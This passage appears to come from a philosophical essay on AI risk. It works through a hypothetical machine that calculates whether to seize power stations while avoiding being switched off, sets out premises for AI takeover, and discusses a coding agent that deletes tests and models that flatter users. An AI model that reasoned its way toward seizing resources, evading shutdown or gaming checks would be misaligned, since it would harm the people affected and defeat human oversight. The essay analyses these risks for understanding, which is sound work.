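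This second reply is right about weak agents, but it becomes less reassuring as an agent gets more capable. Suppose the sand-counter has a 95 per cent chance of an exact count with its present equipment, and would have a 97 per cent chance if it controlled the island's power stations. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the islanders will catch it and switch it off for good, trying to take the power stations reduces its chance of success to 0.90 × 0.97, or about 87 per cent. If better planning cuts the risk of being caught to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96 per cent, and the takeover becomes the better plan. Gallow warns against assuming that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence, because drawbacks depend on an agent's desires and we don't know Sia's, but the chance of being caught depends on skill instead.

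In this example the machine gains only about one percentage point, and it acts on such a small gain because it cares about nothing else. Even slight concern for the islanders might outweigh that gain. Sharadin suspects that reasons to seek extreme resources would usually be very weak. That weakness would protect people from a machine with many other concerns, but not from the sand-counter.

We can predict dangerous behaviour from instrumental rationality only if we also know about the machine's goals and its chances of success. Bostrom took both into account in 2012 when he warned that a machine calculating pi would turn against people if it came to expect to calculate more digits by destroying them than by cooperating with them.

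### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Once the argument has to specify goals and chances of success, it no longer needs the word "intelligence". It can list the abilities that would make a machine dangerous. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does this in his work on power-seeking AI. He discusses systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and political or military strategy, and that can also plan and understand what power would do for them. An argument in this style might run:

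- Premise 1: People may well build machines with these abilities.
- Premise 2: The training methods people use may well give some of these machines goals that conflict with human survival or control.
- Premise 3: Some machines with such goals may well try to take control from people, and succeed.
- Conclusion: There is a serious risk that people will lose control to machines that harm them.

Suppose the first premise has a probability of 0.8, the second 0.3 if the first is true, and the third 0.4 if the first two are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.096, or nearly 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument can support serious concern even if disaster is neither the default nor more likely than not.

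Müller and Cannon originally objected that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, but this version doesn't use the word. They could still object that one of the listed abilities would lead a machine to give up bad goals. Strategy seems their best candidate, but their example of the general didn't show that a good strategist questions final goals.

This version also makes their objection easier to test. Researchers can measure persuasion, hacking and planning separately and check whether systems that do better at one of them also have better goals. If systems above some level of strategic skill reliably gave up harmful goals, whatever their training, that would be strong evidence against Premise 2. Existing experiments have not found this, though they involve much weaker systems than those in Premise 1.

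Müller and Cannon already accept much of the restated argument, since they concede that a badly designed instrumental AI could do catastrophic damage. A machine that accidentally acquired a harmful goal in training would be badly designed. They would still deny that such a machine could permanently escape human control without being able to question its goal. This remaining disagreement matters because people can recover from some catastrophes but not from extinction. But it is narrower than the original disagreement, and engineers would have much the same reasons for caution whichever side is right.

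### Wisdom as a separate faculty

One option is to keep "intelligence" for skill at reaching goals and use "wisdom" for good judgment about whether anyone should pursue a goal at all, as *Architectural Wisdom* proposed in June 2026. The paper proposes adding a separate layer to AI systems that checks an objective before the system acts on it. The layer would have to state how far ahead the system counts consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses nobody could undo.

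The paper's examples are a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back and ignores the injury, and a coding agent that is told to clean up a codebase and deletes the tests. Both are unwise, but they look like ordinary failures to choose good means. The patient wants a healthy back, and the agent's user wants software that works. A better planner with the same final goals would avoid both mistakes.

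The sand-counter is a harder test because it could look centuries ahead and take great care to avoid irreversible losses, such as a storm washing away uncounted sand. Its flaw would show only in whose interests it takes into account. The proposal leaves that to rules that people set and revise, so it ultimately relies on human judgment about goals and doesn't require the machine to have its own.

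Some people would object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be wise without an extra layer. In response, the paper relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which assumes much of what the objector denies. Its better evidence is that faults such as flattering users have persisted as language models have become much more capable. The paper also acknowledges that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is blurred, and it reports no tests of the proposed layer.

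Another option is to use "intelligence" in a broader sense that includes judging ends well. This is closer to what many people mean when they praise someone's intelligence, and to the "general wisdom" in Bostrom's 1998 definition. But it makes the word awkward for discussing risk. The sand-counter would no longer qualify as a superintelligence, so someone could correctly say that no superintelligence would behave like that, even though the machine would be just as dangerous to the people on the island.

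A list of abilities avoids both problems and is the easiest to test, but it may leave out an ability nobody has thought of. "Intelligence" in the narrow sense is a useful shorthand for everything that belongs on the list, as long as nobody treats it as evidence about the machine's goals.

### Fearing a machine's power and trusting its judgment

In November 2026 technology executives argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported on the debate for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, her sources said that many people at Anthropic think humanity should cede some decisions to such systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a few days earlier that nobody should accept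 a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called losing all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he had never favoured such a handover and thought it a terrible idea. He distinguished AI governing society from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. But in a New York Times interview that February, he had said people would want to hand over to AI where lives or safety were at stake.

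The narrow notion of intelligence is enough to explain why someone might fear a superintelligence, but not why anyone should let it govern. The islanders can fear the sand-counter knowing only that its goal is bad for them and that it is good at reaching it. A council considering whether to let a machine decide its budget will want one that forecasts well, and narrow intelligence includes that skill. But the Counter and the Medic forecast equally well and recommend opposite plans. Before the council lets either of them decide, it also needs to know what that machine is trying to achieve and how it would choose between conflicting goals.

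Specific tasks are easier to delegate because people have usually settled the aim beforehand. Everyone wants a cancer drug to kill the tumour and spare the patient, and doctors can test whether it does. A machine that designs such drugs must be highly skilled and must pursue that aim, but it needn't be a good judge of which aims are worth pursuing.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, remarks that the industry is finding it harder to separate the question of machines governing people from that of machines doing more of people's work. One reason is that many tasks include choices between ends. Even a task as specific as allocating a hospital's intensive-care beds requires weighing a young patient's chances against an older patient's greater need. The hospital can set those weights itself and leave only the forecasting to a machine. Otherwise, it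 is trusting the machine's ends as well as its skill.

Amodei's objection to government by AI would apply even to a machine with excellent judgment about which goals are worth pursuing. Advocates of autocracy have long claimed that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this reply also "applies word for word against governance by AI". If he is right, the council would have good reason to keep the final vote for itself even if it were sure that the Medic was wiser than any of its members.
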